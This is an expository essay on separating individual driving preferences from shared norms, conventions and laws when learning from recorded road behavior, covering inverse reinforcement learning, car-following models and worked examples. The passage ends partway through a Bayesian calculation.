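# Learning norms versus learning individual preferences from observed road behavior

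## What a recording of driving can reveal: preferences, conventions, norms and laws

Engineers who build automated cars and researchers who simulate traffic train their systems largely on recordings of people driving, called demonstrations. A demonstration contains positions, speeds and steering, and often the movements of nearby cars, but not the driver's reasons. Those reasons matter because people drive as they do partly from personal taste and partly because of rules they share with other road users. A system that confuses the two will carry the wrong behavior over to new passengers and new places.

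Suppose a camera films a person driving at 44 km/h on an empty street with a 30 km/h limit. (*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (johanna.be, 2026) gives this as the average speed of a Tesla driving itself on the Brussels 30 km/h stretches where it broke the limit.) The driver may like speed. Perhaps everyone on this street drives that way and the driver goes along. Perhaps slower drivers here get honked at or tailgated, and this driver has learned to expect it. A parked van may have hidden the sign. Or the driver may go that fast on any street of that width out of habit, without thinking about it. All five explanations fit the film, but they predict different behavior from the same driver on other streets and from other drivers on this one.

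| Explanation | The same driver elsewhere | Other drivers here |
|---|---|---|
| Likes speed | Drives fast on most streets, whatever the others do | Speeds vary from person to person, many near 30 |
| Everyone here drives so | Matches the local pace, and slows where others are slow | Most cars do about 44 |
| Others would press a slower driver | Slows down where nobody minds | Most do about 44, and the slow ones get horns and tailgating |
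| Missed the sign | Keeps to the limit where the sign is plain | Strangers to the street speed, regulars mostly do not |
| Habit | Does about 44 on streets that look alike, whatever the limit | No particular pattern |

More than one row can also be true at once, since a driver who likes speed may live on a fast street. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe the same problem in a foreign cafeteria. One diner carries a tray across the room to a return rack. From this diner alone, an observer can't tell whether the person likes returning trays or is following a rule. A second diner leaves a tray on the table, which is evidence against a rule, but a third then scolds the second, which is evidence for one.

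### What people want, what they do and what they approve of

A preference, here, is what one person wants from a drive regardless of what anyone else expects, such as a shorter trip, a smoother ride, or more room behind the truck ahead. It would persist even if other people behaved differently. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives the example of tooth-brushing, which people do whether or not they expect others to do it. A driver who leaves a long gap on both crowded and deserted roads, in Naples and in Oslo, probably has such a preference.

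Much of what drivers do depends on other drivers, though. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. A descriptive norm influences people by giving them evidence that an action is probably sensible, and an injunctive norm does so through the prospect of approval or blame. Parking nose first is a descriptive norm without an injunctive one in many parking lots, where nearly every driver does it but nobody minds the one who backs in.

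What people do and what they approve of are easy to confuse because the two usually match. To separate them, Cialdini and colleagues put a large handbill urging careful driving under the wipers of 139 visitors' cars in a hospital parking garage with no trash can in sight. The experimenters had either littered the floor or swept it. 41% of visitors dropped the handbill when the floor was littered, compared with 11% when it was clean. In some runs an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the floor, and the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Visitors presumably disapproved of littering equally in both conditions, since that disapproval is strong and widespread. Someone who saw only the counts from the littered floor could easily conclude that these people saw little wrong with littering.

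FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues that upheld the main result, again finding that the state of the surroundings affected littering. The replication also found that a single piece of litter can be enough to prompt people to litter, whereas the original team had expected a single piece to make them litter less.

Bicchieri's definition of a descriptive norm is stricter. In the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, a descriptive norm exists only where people prefer to do something on the condition that enough others do it. Bicchieri calls beliefs about what others do "empirical expectations". Everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter, but each person has a private reason to, so Bicchieri considers this only a collective habit. The same is true of drivers who all slow for an icy bend. A camera can record how many cars slow, but not which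 drivers would have slowed even if others had not. It can therefore establish a descriptive norm only in the looser sense used by Cialdini and colleagues, which is what most people in a place in fact do.

### Conventions and social norms

Some behavior is common because people need to match each other. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis describes several people driving on the same winding two-lane roads. The drivers care little whether they keep left or right, as long as the others do the same, so each picks a side by guessing what the rest will pick. Once they all keep right, nobody can do better by switching alone. Lewis calls this an equilibrium, and all keeping left is another. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the case as a two-player game in which each player gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

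A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity that almost everyone follows and expects almost everyone else to follow, and that almost everyone wants any further person to follow too, given that the rest do. People must also roughly agree in their preferences, and all of this must be common knowledge. Finally, the same people would have wanted any further person to follow some rival regularity if almost everyone had followed that one instead. This last condition excludes much shared behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that eating, sleeping and breathing are not conventions, although everyone does them, while driving on the right in the United States is.

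In traffic, 44 km/h could be partly a convention, because cars flow more easily at matched speeds and 40 or 48 would work as well. But the street in the film is empty, so a need to coordinate with other drivers cannot explain the speed, unless it is a habit from busier hours.

Following a convention is in everyone's interest, but social norms cover cases where people would gain by not complying. For example, a driver could pass a line of cars waiting for a highway exit, squeeze in at the front and save a few minutes at the others' expense. According to Bicchieri, a rule against doing this is a social norm if enough people know the rule, know that it applies in this situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation that enough others wait their turn. The second is a normative expectation that enough others think one ought to wait and may punish those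 who do not. Such a punishment is called a sanction, and on the road it is usually a horn or a gesture. If drivers lose the empirical expectation because everyone is cutting in, those who were waiting feel like fools and stop. If they lose only the normative expectation, they find it hard to resist cutting in.

The "ought" in the second belief expresses an obligation. Bicchieri notes that when people say one ought to drive on the right, the word can mean only that one should do so if one wants to stay alive.

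On this account, recordings can fail to reveal a social norm because, unlike a convention, it can exist without being followed at all. Norms that forbid something are also hard to detect, since obeying them produces no visible act. If no car in a month of video cuts into the exit line, the reason may be a norm, a police post, or a line too short to bother with. Bicchieri holds that nobody can tell which without finding out what people believe and expect. People may also follow a norm that most of them dislike because each assumes the others obey out of conviction, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. For example, every regular driver on the 44 km/h street might prefer to drive at 30.

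The driver in the film may still be following a norm even though the road was empty. Nobody was there to honk, which is some evidence against fear of pressure as the explanation, but Bicchieri observes that people often follow norms when no sanction is possible. For example, a traveler tips at a roadside diner even though he will never see the waiter again.

Conventions can also become social norms. A stock trader who uses the wrong hand signal loses a sale but harms no one else, so nobody is angry. A reckless driver endangers other people, who come to want everyone to obey the traffic rules and blame those who do not. Keeping to the right is therefore a convention supported by a social norm, and the law also requires it. These labels describe why a regularity persists, and one regularity can persist for several reasons.

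### Laws and habits

A legal rule is written down, and officials enforce it with formal penalties. At a Belgian junction without lights or priority signs, for example, drivers must yield to traffic from the right (code-de-la-route.be, *Basic road traffic rules in Belgium*, 2025). A legal rule binds whether or not people follow it, so the limit is still 30 even if every car on the street does 44. Social norms may be enforced only informally, through anything from gossip to open blame, or not at all.

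A habit is a repeated way of acting that the driver may neither want on reflection nor think right. Bicchieri groups habits with norms as rules that people follow without weighing up the situation, which is why the two look alike to an observer. When circumstances change, a habit can conflict with the norm. In the first days of a visit to England, Bicchieri has to pay special attention when driving, because keeping left feels unnatural and she could make a dangerous mistake when tired. A visitor who drifts to the right there does not want to be on that side and knows that the law and other drivers require keeping left.

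These forces can all act on one driver. A resident of the 30 km/h street might be happy to drive at the legal limit, but most cars do 44, and one of them closes up behind and honks. The Belgian rules allow the horn only where an accident is imminent, so the driver behind is breaking the law to punish someone for obeying the speed limit. The resident speeds up to 44. A recording that starts a moment later, with the second car out of frame, shows only a car doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h street.

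### Two ways to learn from a recording

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys the two main ways machines learn from demonstrations. In behavior cloning, engineers collect many examples, each pairing a situation with what the human did in it, and adjust a neural network until its output comes close to the human's action. An early system, ALVINN, turned camera images directly into steering commands. Given enough film of the street in question, a network trained this way will drive at about 44 there. The pairs don't include the driver's reason, so a driver who likes speed and one who missed the sign teach the network the same thing.

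Cloning also has a technical weakness. Small errors take the car into situations the human drivers never encountered, and because the network has no examples of these, its errors compound.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer the purpose behind the driving. It assumes that the driver was acting more or less sensibly toward some goal, and it searches for a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, under which the recorded driving scores better than the alternatives. The formula might add points for time saved and subtract points for hard braking or getting close to other cars. IRL has an advantage over copying because engineers can then have a car plan its own driving to score well, including on streets that aren't in the data.

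But many formulas fit the same recording. A large reward for saving time, a reward for keeping to the usual local pace, or a penalty for annoying the car behind would each produce 44 km/h. Rahmani and colleagues call the problem "inherently ill-posed". The usual remedy, maximum entropy IRL, picks the formula that makes the recorded drives most probable while assuming as little else as possible about how people drive. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be the driver's actual reason.

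Another difficulty is that IRL assumes drivers act sensibly toward their goals. A driver who missed the sign or was driving out of habit may have sped despite wanting to obey it. If the formula doesn't allow for mistakes, IRL will infer that the driver prefers to speed.

The survey lists social norms, along with speed, comfort and safety, among the things that human preferences trade off. Treating norms as part of preferences may be good enough for simulating traffic, where the cars only need to behave like real ones. It is a poor basis for a car that has to work out which parts of a driver's behavior to keep when the passenger or the city changes.

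### Why the difference matters in practice

Preferences belong to individuals, so a car may adapt to whoever is on board, accelerating briskly for one passenger and driving gently for the next. Some of the IRL work in the survey already learns personalized rewards. Conventions depend on location, so a car that crosses from Calais to Dover has to switch sides of the road even though its passenger's tastes haven't changed. Less obvious local differences are harder to handle, and Rahmani and colleagues report that models predicting where road users will go next generalize poorly across regions and driving cultures.

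A law applies to everyone it covers, regardless of their preferences or what their neighbors do. Police in Zwijnaarde, East Flanders, stopped the rider of a speed pedelec, an electric bike that can reach 45 km/h, for doing 41 in a 30 km/h zone. The fine was 55 euros, the same as for a moped, according to VRT NWS's *Cyclist fined for speeding at 41km/h*.

So how a system should treat the speed of the car in the film depends on its cause. If the driver likes going fast, the system can honor that preference on roads with a higher limit. If the driver was matching the pace of the street or responding to pressure from behind, the recording is evidence about Brussels traffic, which a car there could use to predict the movements of nearby vehicles but which would mislead it elsewhere. If the sign was hidden, the system can learn something about reading signs, but it should leave out the 44 as an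 error.

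## Modeling one driver, and why one driver's record is not enough

A modeler who wants to know why a car was doing 44 km/h on a 30 km/h street will usually start with its driver. The procedure is much the same for any model. The modeler first chooses the features, which are the quantities the model takes into account, such as speed, acceleration, position in the lane and headway (the distance or time to the car in front). Someone then drives while instruments record those quantities, and a computer adjusts the numbers in the model until the simulated driving is close to the real driving. Finally, the modeler tests the fitted model on recordings that were not used to fit it.

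The choice of features shapes the result before any fitting starts. If the list leaves out horns, the fitted model will explain a driver's response to honking by something it does include, probably a preference for speed.

### Desired speed in a classical model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000, and it has become the most cited of the classical models of how one car follows another, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025). It gives the driver's acceleration at each moment:

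acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

Here v is the current speed, v₀ the desired speed and a the maximum acceleration. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car gains speed until v reaches v₀. Behind another car the last term grows as the gap shrinks, and the car slows down. The desired gap has a formula of its own:

desired gap = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

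The first part, s₀, is the distance the driver leaves at a standstill. T is the desired time gap to the car ahead. The last part matters only when the driver is closing in on that car. Δv is the difference in speed between the two cars, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) uses a desired speed of 120 km/h and a time gap of 1.5 seconds in its simulations. At 50 km/h, that time gap is about 21 meters.

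These numbers look like a list of one person's preferences, and different parts of a drive reveal different ones. Cruising on an open road shows v₀, steady following shows T, queues show s₀, and periods when traffic speeds up or slows down show a and b. Zhou and colleagues add that this match is only approximate, since several of the numbers act together in any one situation.

Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted the model to three drivers on a one-lane road in Stuttgart. A radar in each driver's car had measured the gap to the car ahead for four to seven minutes of rush-hour traffic. Kesting and Treiber simulated a car following the real car ahead and searched for the parameter values that made the simulated gap match the recorded one. They compared gaps instead of speeds because a fit that gets the gaps right also gets the average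 speed right, whereas small errors in speed can add up to a large error in the gap.

The estimated desired speed for one driver was 58 km/h, the highest speed in that recording. For the other two it was about 250 km/h, the upper limit Kesting and Treiber had set for the search. Those two drivers probably didn't want to go that fast in Stuttgart. Both were stuck behind other cars for the whole recording, so any desired speed between 60 and 250 km/h fitted their driving about equally well.

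A few minutes of open road would solve that problem. But v₀ is only the speed at which the driver stops accelerating, and people stop accelerating for many reasons. Someone who wants to do 80 but worries about a fine might settle at 58, and so might someone who likes driving at 58, yet in the model 58 would be the "desired" speed for both.

The best-fitting values can also differ from what an observer would measure directly. In *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018), the fitted desired speeds averaged 105.6 km/h, compared with 82.1 km/h measured from the recordings. The fitted time gaps were about half the observed ones, 0.88 seconds compared with 1.80. Yet the model reproduced the spacing between cars better with the fitted values. This better fit is only weak evidence that the values describe anything in the driver's mind.

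A single driver's behavior also varies. The third Stuttgart driver left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 meters when stopping at three red lights. When Kesting and Treiber applied each driver's fitted numbers to the other two, the error for this driver rose from 13% to 27% with one set and 41% with the other. For the first driver, it rose only from about 21% to 29%. The fitted numbers therefore reflect something specific to the recording, though it may be that afternoon's traffic as much as the person. Kesting and Treiber attribute much of the remaining error to drivers varying from one moment to the next.

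### Fitting a reward

The Intelligent Driver Model fixes in advance what the driver is after. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves this more open, and asks how much weight the driver gives to each feature. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability that a driver takes a particular trajectory is

P(trajectory) = exp(w · f) / Z

where f lists the trajectory's totals on each feature, w lists the weights, and w · f multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Better-scoring trajectories are more likely, but the driver sometimes takes a worse one.

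Suppose a driver regularly comes up behind the same slow truck. Compared with staying behind, passing saves 10 seconds but requires one hard braking. If the driver passes three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and under the formula passing must score higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. That gives one equation for two weights. A weight of 0.11 per second saved and 0 for braking fits the record, and so does 0.21 per second saved and −1 for each hard braking. Observing the driver in other situations, where passing saves more time or needs no braking, would narrow down the weights.

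To find the weights, the computer starts from a guess, calculates the average amount of each feature in the model's own trajectories, and compares this with the recorded driving. If the model brakes hard more often than the driver did, the computer increases the penalty on hard braking and tries again. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that this works because the difference between the two averages is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the recordings more probable. The search ends when the averages match. Since nobody can list every path a car might take, *HAD-Gen* (2025) generates a limited number of trajectories from the same starting point and uses them to approximate the full sum Z.

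Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2008, tested it on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the trips held back for testing.

Rawat and Rust also compare two readings of the randomness in the formula. Economists, who arrived at nearly the same mathematics independently, assume that the driver always picks the best option but responds to things that the recorder misses, such as a pothole or a full bladder. Bayesian IRL, another tradition, treats departures from the best option as errors. When the driver in the example stays behind the truck one time in four, this may be a considered choice or a slip. Both readings use formulas of the same form, so fitting them to the driver's record does not show which reading is right.

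Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied this kind of fitting to personal driving style in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015). They proposed that a buyer drive the car for a while so that the software could fit a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed), which the car would then use to plan its own trajectories. The buyer would not have to tune dozens of settings for acceleration and distance. Using data from real drivers, they showed that the method could reproduce different styles.

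Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues added other people to the reward in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which expresses as an angle how someone trades their own benefit against that of others. Estimating this angle from how cars moved cut the error of their predictions by 25%. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, use the same idea with the reward

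R = (own reward) × cos α + (others' reward) × sin α

A driver with α = 0° counts only their own reward, one with α = 45° weighs their own and the other driver's reward equally, and one with α = 90° counts only the other driver's. Suppose that letting a car merge delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 5 seconds. Letting the car in then scores above zero when 5 sin α exceeds 2 cos α, which means α is above roughly 22°.

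But a driver may let the car in because people at that merge take turns and honk at anyone who doesn't. That driver also gets an angle above 22° and looks considerate. The others' reward in *SocialTraj* may include credit for safe headways and considerate lane changes, so someone who follows the local rules about these will score as caring about other people. *SocialTraj* uses the angle to predict where cars will go in the next few seconds, and the driver's reason for yielding may not matter for that. But anyone who treats the angle as a character trait could be wrong to expect the same angle from that driver in another city.

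More recent systems give the passenger some control over driving style. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce style to a single number, roughly from calm to aggressive, which the user can set. They define driving style as "behavioral preferences" shaped by experiences, habits and needs, and assume that people want a car to drive as they do. Whether people want this is an open question, and the definition mixes what drivers want with what they merely tend to do. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a driver's long-term record with spoken-style instructions for twenty kinds of situation. An instruction that counts as aggressive raises the preferred speed and the reward's weight on efficiency, so the "preference" partly reflects how the engineers interpreted the wording.

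*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compares five ways of learning a personal style. IRL scored lowest, at 0.659 on a measure of similarity to the driver, against 0.706 for the researchers' own method and 0.681 for behavior cloning. The researchers also ran different drivers' models through identical scenes, a sensible way to separate the driver's effect from the situation's. The models drove differently from one another, but on one of the two routes their similarity to one another (0.638) was only slightly lower than the similarity between a personal model and the impersonal baseline (0.641). Even a large difference would not have shown why the drivers differ.

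### Ten pairs in an office corridor

Morales and Ferreri's October 2026 study, *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, used single-seat electric vehicles that people drive on footpaths and indoors, where car-like traffic rules do not apply. Ten pairs of people who knew each other drove around an office floor for a total of 409 minutes, talking as they went. Half of the runs had traffic cones in the way.

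The features included the distance between the two vehicles, how nearly level they were, speed, acceleration, position in the corridor and progress along the route. For most of these, Morales and Ferreri set a target, such as a separation of about 1.4 meters, and the reward fell as a vehicle deviated from it. At each of 900 sampled moments, the software generated a set of possible movements for the next three seconds and treated the one closest to the driver's real movement as the driver's choice. Maximum-entropy IRL then found the weights that made those choices most probable.

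To validate the weights, they refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair and testing on that pair's choices. On a scale where 1 means that the model ranked the driver's actual choice first and 0.5 is chance, the average was 0.898, and no pair fell below 0.848. The average log-likelihoods imply that the model typically gave the movement a new driver chose a probability of about 1 in 29, compared with 1 in 118 for a random guess and 1 in 44 for the same model with all weights equal. On a logarithmic scale, the equal-weight model achieved about 70% of the improvement over guessing, so most of the success came from choosing good features and targets, and the rest came from fitting the weights.

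Morales and Ferreri describe this as a test of whether the preferences generalize across people. It is a good test of whether the weights generalize, but a personal preference should differ between people, or at least be able to. Weights that fit other drivers nearly as well as the drivers they came from describe what the drivers had in common, and these drivers had a lot in common. The experimenters had told them to ride side by side, and they drove the same model of vehicle through the same corridors, which were at most 2.6 meters wide. They may also have shared a sense of how close two people should be when they talk. Morales and Ferreri took this possibility seriously enough to pair people of equal seniority, since differences in status are known to change how near people come to each other.

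The recorded speeds cluster at 1.24 m/s because the vehicle's speed governor cuts in there. Morales and Ferreri, who knew how the machine worked, note that this speed is "not a preference", but someone with only the log might mistake it for one. A speed limit enforced by reliable cameras would produce a similar cluster in recorded road traffic, as would a widely shared belief about what speeds the police tolerate.

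Weights fitted to single moments miss problems that build up over a whole run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, so the planner uses several weights that differ from the fitted ones. In simulation without cones, it kept the vehicles side by side 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 53% to 56% for the human drivers. It also held a steady separation of about 1.16 meters between the lanes of travel, whereas people switched every few seconds between a close diagonal and a wider formation. The planner's driving is probably better for conversation than the people's, but it is doubtful as a model of their preferences because it follows the experimenters' instruction more closely than they did.

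### Three drivers doing 60 in a 50 zone

On a public road one of the shared influences is the law, and a small example shows why a single driver's speed cannot separate it from taste. Suppose that a driver picks the speed v that maximizes

−(v − v*)² − λ · max(0, v − L)

The first term represents the driver's personal preference and is highest when they drive at v*, the speed they would choose on this road if there were no limit. The second term is a penalty for each km/h above the limit L, and λ is the weight the driver gives to the rule.

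Above the limit, the best speed is v* − λ/2. A driver who does 60 in a 50 zone might therefore prefer 60 and not care about the limit (v* = 60, λ = 0), prefer 65 and care a little (v* = 65, λ = 10), or prefer 80 and care a lot (v* = 80, λ = 40). All three would drive at 60, and a researcher could not tell them apart from a year of footage of this street. In the Intelligent Driver Model, they would all have a desired speed of 60.

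A different limit might.

| Driver | 30 zone | 50 zone | 70 zone | 90 zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes 60, ignores the limit | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Likes 65, minds a little | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Likes 80, minds a lot | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

In the 70 zone, the three drivers choose different speeds. The driver who prefers 80 drives at the limit, because the penalty for each further km/h outweighs the gain. That speed only shows that the driver prefers at least 70, so an observer also needs to see them in the 90 zone to learn that they prefer 80. A stricter limit would not help tell the three apart, since they would all drive at 60 in the 30 zone.

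The scatter in a driver's speed could in principle distinguish the three drivers, but it is hard to use in practice. Suppose the choice is noisy, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and the speed typically varies by 5 km/h around 60. Above 50 the three drivers still produce the same pattern. Below 50 the penalty is gone, so the driver who would like 80 has no reason left to go slowly and should appear at 45 about 55 times less often than the one who likes 60. But 45 is rare even for the driver who likes 60, and on a real street most of the moments at 45 would come from a bend, a cyclist or a slow van. The difference also depends on the exact shape of the formula, which nobody knows.

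So it's better to compare zones, but roads with a limit of 70 usually differ in more than their limit. They tend to have wider lanes, gentler curves and fewer crossings, and drivers may like to go faster on them whatever the limit. The driver who ignores limits and likes 60 on the narrow street may like 70 on the wide road. They would then do 70 there, exactly like the law-minded driver who would prefer 80 but keeps to the limit. Rahmani and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that a reward IRL has recovered on one road may not carry over to another with a different layout or density of traffic.

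It would help to observe the drivers on the same road with a different speed limit. Cities do change limits without rebuilding the street, but the table shows that these three drivers would not react to a lower one. Raising the limit from 50 to 70 would be more informative, but the city would have to leave the cameras and patrols alone, because otherwise λ might change along with L.

### Why more of the same data does not help

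The speed example has only two unknowns. A more flexible reward allows more rival explanations, and even unlimited data would not rule them all out. As Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, even if we knew exactly what a person does in every situation, multiple rewards would always fit that behavior, and they can lead to different behavior in a new setting.

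Rawat and Rust show why different preferences can explain the same driving record. How often a driver chooses each option reveals only the differences in value between the options. In the truck example, passing was worth 1.1 more than staying behind, but the driver's choices don't reveal how much of that 1.1 comes from the moment itself, perhaps the pleasure of accelerating, and how much from what the driver expects later, such as arriving early. A modeler can therefore add a bonus for reaching some situation, say the ring road, and subtract the same bonus for leaving it, without changing the predicted behavior.

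The two formulas can predict different driving when conditions change. The altered formula credits the driver at the moment of turning toward the ring road, based on the old odds of getting there. If roadworks now send that turn somewhere else, the driver still gets the credit but never the matching deduction. No recording made before the roadworks could have told the two formulas apart.

One way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward of some option is known, for example that staying in the lane is worth zero in every situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but its predictions for new circumstances may fail. More encouragingly, Cao and colleagues (2021), cited by Rawat and Rust, showed that observing the same person in two environments where the same actions have different enough effects determines the reward up to a constant. In driving, that might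 mean observing the same person in a light car and in a loaded van. But the person's wants have to stay the same in both, and that condition fails when the road changes along with the speed limit.

An engineer may still have to set a car's speed in the 70 zone knowing only that its owner does 60 in the 50 zone. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods by how they make that choice. A "best-case" method picks any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the true one, so it could give 60, 65 or 70. A "worst-case" method minimizes the largest possible disappointment, which gives 67.5. Averaging the three drivers' rewards gives about 68.3. Lazzati and Metelli favor averaging over a carefully chosen part of the set of rewards that fit, which seems a fair compromise, though in this example averaging gives a speed that none of the three drivers would choose.

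In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann drop IRL's assumption that people act sensibly toward their goals. They split a person into a reward and a planner, where the planner turns wants into actions, mistakes included. They prove that the simplest pair that fits the behavior need not be the right one. A driver who does 44 past a hidden 30 sign might want to obey the law and have missed the sign. But the same behavior also fits someone who wants to do exactly what they did and does it flawlessly, someone who wants the exact opposite and gets everything wrong, or someone who wants nothing and just behaves this way.

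Those last three accounts are absurd, but each needs only a description of the behavior plus a line or two, so each is about as simple as any account of the behavior can be. The sensible account also has to specify which parts of the behavior were wanted and which were errors, and there's no reason to expect that to make it shorter. The flawless driver even turns up in ordinary estimation. Rawat and Rust point out that a modeler can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which fits the behavior perfectly but doesn't explain it.

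Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring what people want from their behavior requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the recording. They do not conclude that such inference is impossible. People guess each other's aims all day and mostly get by. The assumption is easy enough to defend for the hidden sign, but harder for a driver who tailgates every morning and says afterward that it was stupid.

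The economist Amartya Sen found a different weakness in inferring what people want from their choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Judged by outcomes alone, these choices are inconsistent, because the guest chooses an apple over nothing only when another apple is left. But the guest likes apples the same amount in both cases, and the choices differ because of a rule against taking the last one.

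A driver can follow such a rule too, such as never being the fastest on the road. With other cars doing 50, 55 and 60, this driver chooses 55, but drops to 50 when the cars doing 60 turn off. No reward that depends only on the driver's own speed can fit both choices, because it would have to rank 55 both above and below 50. A reward can fit both if the modeler adds the speeds of the other cars as a feature. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen describes another way to represent such cases, as people pursuing their aims within limits they impose on themselves, which is close to what engineers call a constraint.

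This kind of inconsistency is one of the few hints of a norm that a single driver's record can contain. It is only a hint because people can also learn something from which options are available. In Sen's example, a guest would happily stay for tea but leaves when the host also offers cocaine. Similarly, the driver who slows down when the fast cars disappear may have concluded that their drivers saw a police car.

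### When the reason can stay unknown

Many useful predictions don't require knowing a driver's reasons. A car merging in the 50 zone needs to predict where the vehicle next to it will be in three seconds, and all three drivers in the example will be doing 60. Their reasons make no difference until something changes. Rawat and Rust describe what is probably the largest use of IRL so far, in which Google researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%. A driver may avoid a certain junction because they dislike the hill or fear the other drivers, but the reason hardly matters for suggesting a route.

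Some predictions about changed conditions are also safe. Rawat and Rust cite 2021 work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that certain "what if" questions have the same answer under every reward that fits. In the speed example, if the city lowers the limit from 50 to 30, all three drivers stay at 60, so the city can predict the result without knowing which driver it is dealing with, provided that the formula is roughly right. If it raises the limit to 70, the result depends on the driver.

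A car that drives on someone's behalf will constantly have to choose a speed on roads where it has never seen its owner drive. It can't work out that speed from more hours of the owner driving on the same street. It might from recordings of other people on that street, since a limit or a custom should affect many of them at once, unlike a personal taste.

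## Using many drivers to separate shared rules from personal aims

The drivers on a street want different things. One is late for work, another is looking for parking, and a third enjoys going fast. If all three slow to 20 km/h outside the same school, a shared rule explains it better than personal taste, because people with such different aims would only want the same thing at the same spot by coincidence. Tan and Ong, who posed the cafeteria problem, treat a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares. An observer can therefore pool evidence about it from everyone who passes, but learns about one driver's desires mainly from that driver.

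### Why learn norms at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against designing AI systems that skip the norms and give each user what they want, such as a car that drives however its passenger prefers. (Tan also co-wrote the cafeteria study.) People's preferences change with context and over time, they partly come from the norms around them, and some are unacceptable to others, such as a wish to cut into the exit line. Adding up everyone's preferences doesn't solve this, since someone would have to decide how many minutes saved for one driver make up for frightening another.

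Tan and colleagues would instead have each system follow standards that fit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars. A car can still serve its passenger within those limits. They also expect this approach to be easier in practice, because a system has to learn a limited set of constraints rather than a vast number of preferences. People who would never agree on how to weigh time against comfort and risk may still agree to take turns at a merge. The legal scholar Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, makes a similar case for AI in general and adds that a fixed written document is not enough because norms change.

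People may fail to agree. Tan and colleagues reply that this does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders, since it can follow each user's own preferences. Disagreement becomes dangerous mainly when it harms other people. This argument applies less to cars than to writing assistants, because almost anything a car does at speed puts someone else at some risk.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a car must interpret the rules it learns. Suppose it has learned never to cross a solid center line, and a broken-down truck blocks its lane. A person would check for oncoming traffic and go around, because the line is there to prevent head-on collisions. A car that applies the rule literally would wait until the truck is moved. Recognizing the exception requires knowing what the rule is for, which brings back much of the problem of learning what people value. Recordings weaken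 this objection a little, because people share many of the exceptions as well as the rules, and a large collection will include plenty of cars passing stopped trucks. But it will include few examples of rarer situations, where the car needs more than the learned rule.

Demski points out in *Learning Normativity* that norms come from negotiation between people, so they need not maximize any particular set of values. Demski thinks people's behavior provides a lot of information about norms, but not enough to learn them from. The amount of information depends heavily on whose driving the observer has seen.

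### Five slow passes

Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to drivers on a residential street having a norm of slowing down. About 30% of drivers like to go slowly whether or not there is a norm. The observer can't see which drivers these are, but knows how often each kind of driver goes slowly.

| | With the norm | Without the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Likes going slowly (30% of drivers) | 95% | 90% |
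| Does not (70% of drivers) | 80% | 10% |

A car passes slowly. With the norm, the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845. Without the norm, it is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34. Bayes' rule multiplies each chance by the starting probability of that explanation and takes the norm's share of the total:

(0.5 × 0.845) / (0.5 × 0.845 + 0.5 × 0.34) = 0.71

Now the same driver comes past four more times, slowly each time. A driver who likes going slowly likes it on every pass, so the observer has to work out the chance of five slow passes for each kind of driver, and only then average over the two kinds:

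With the norm: 0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.80⁵ = 0.4615

Without the norm: 0.3 × 0.90⁵ + 0.7 × 0.10⁵ = 0.1772

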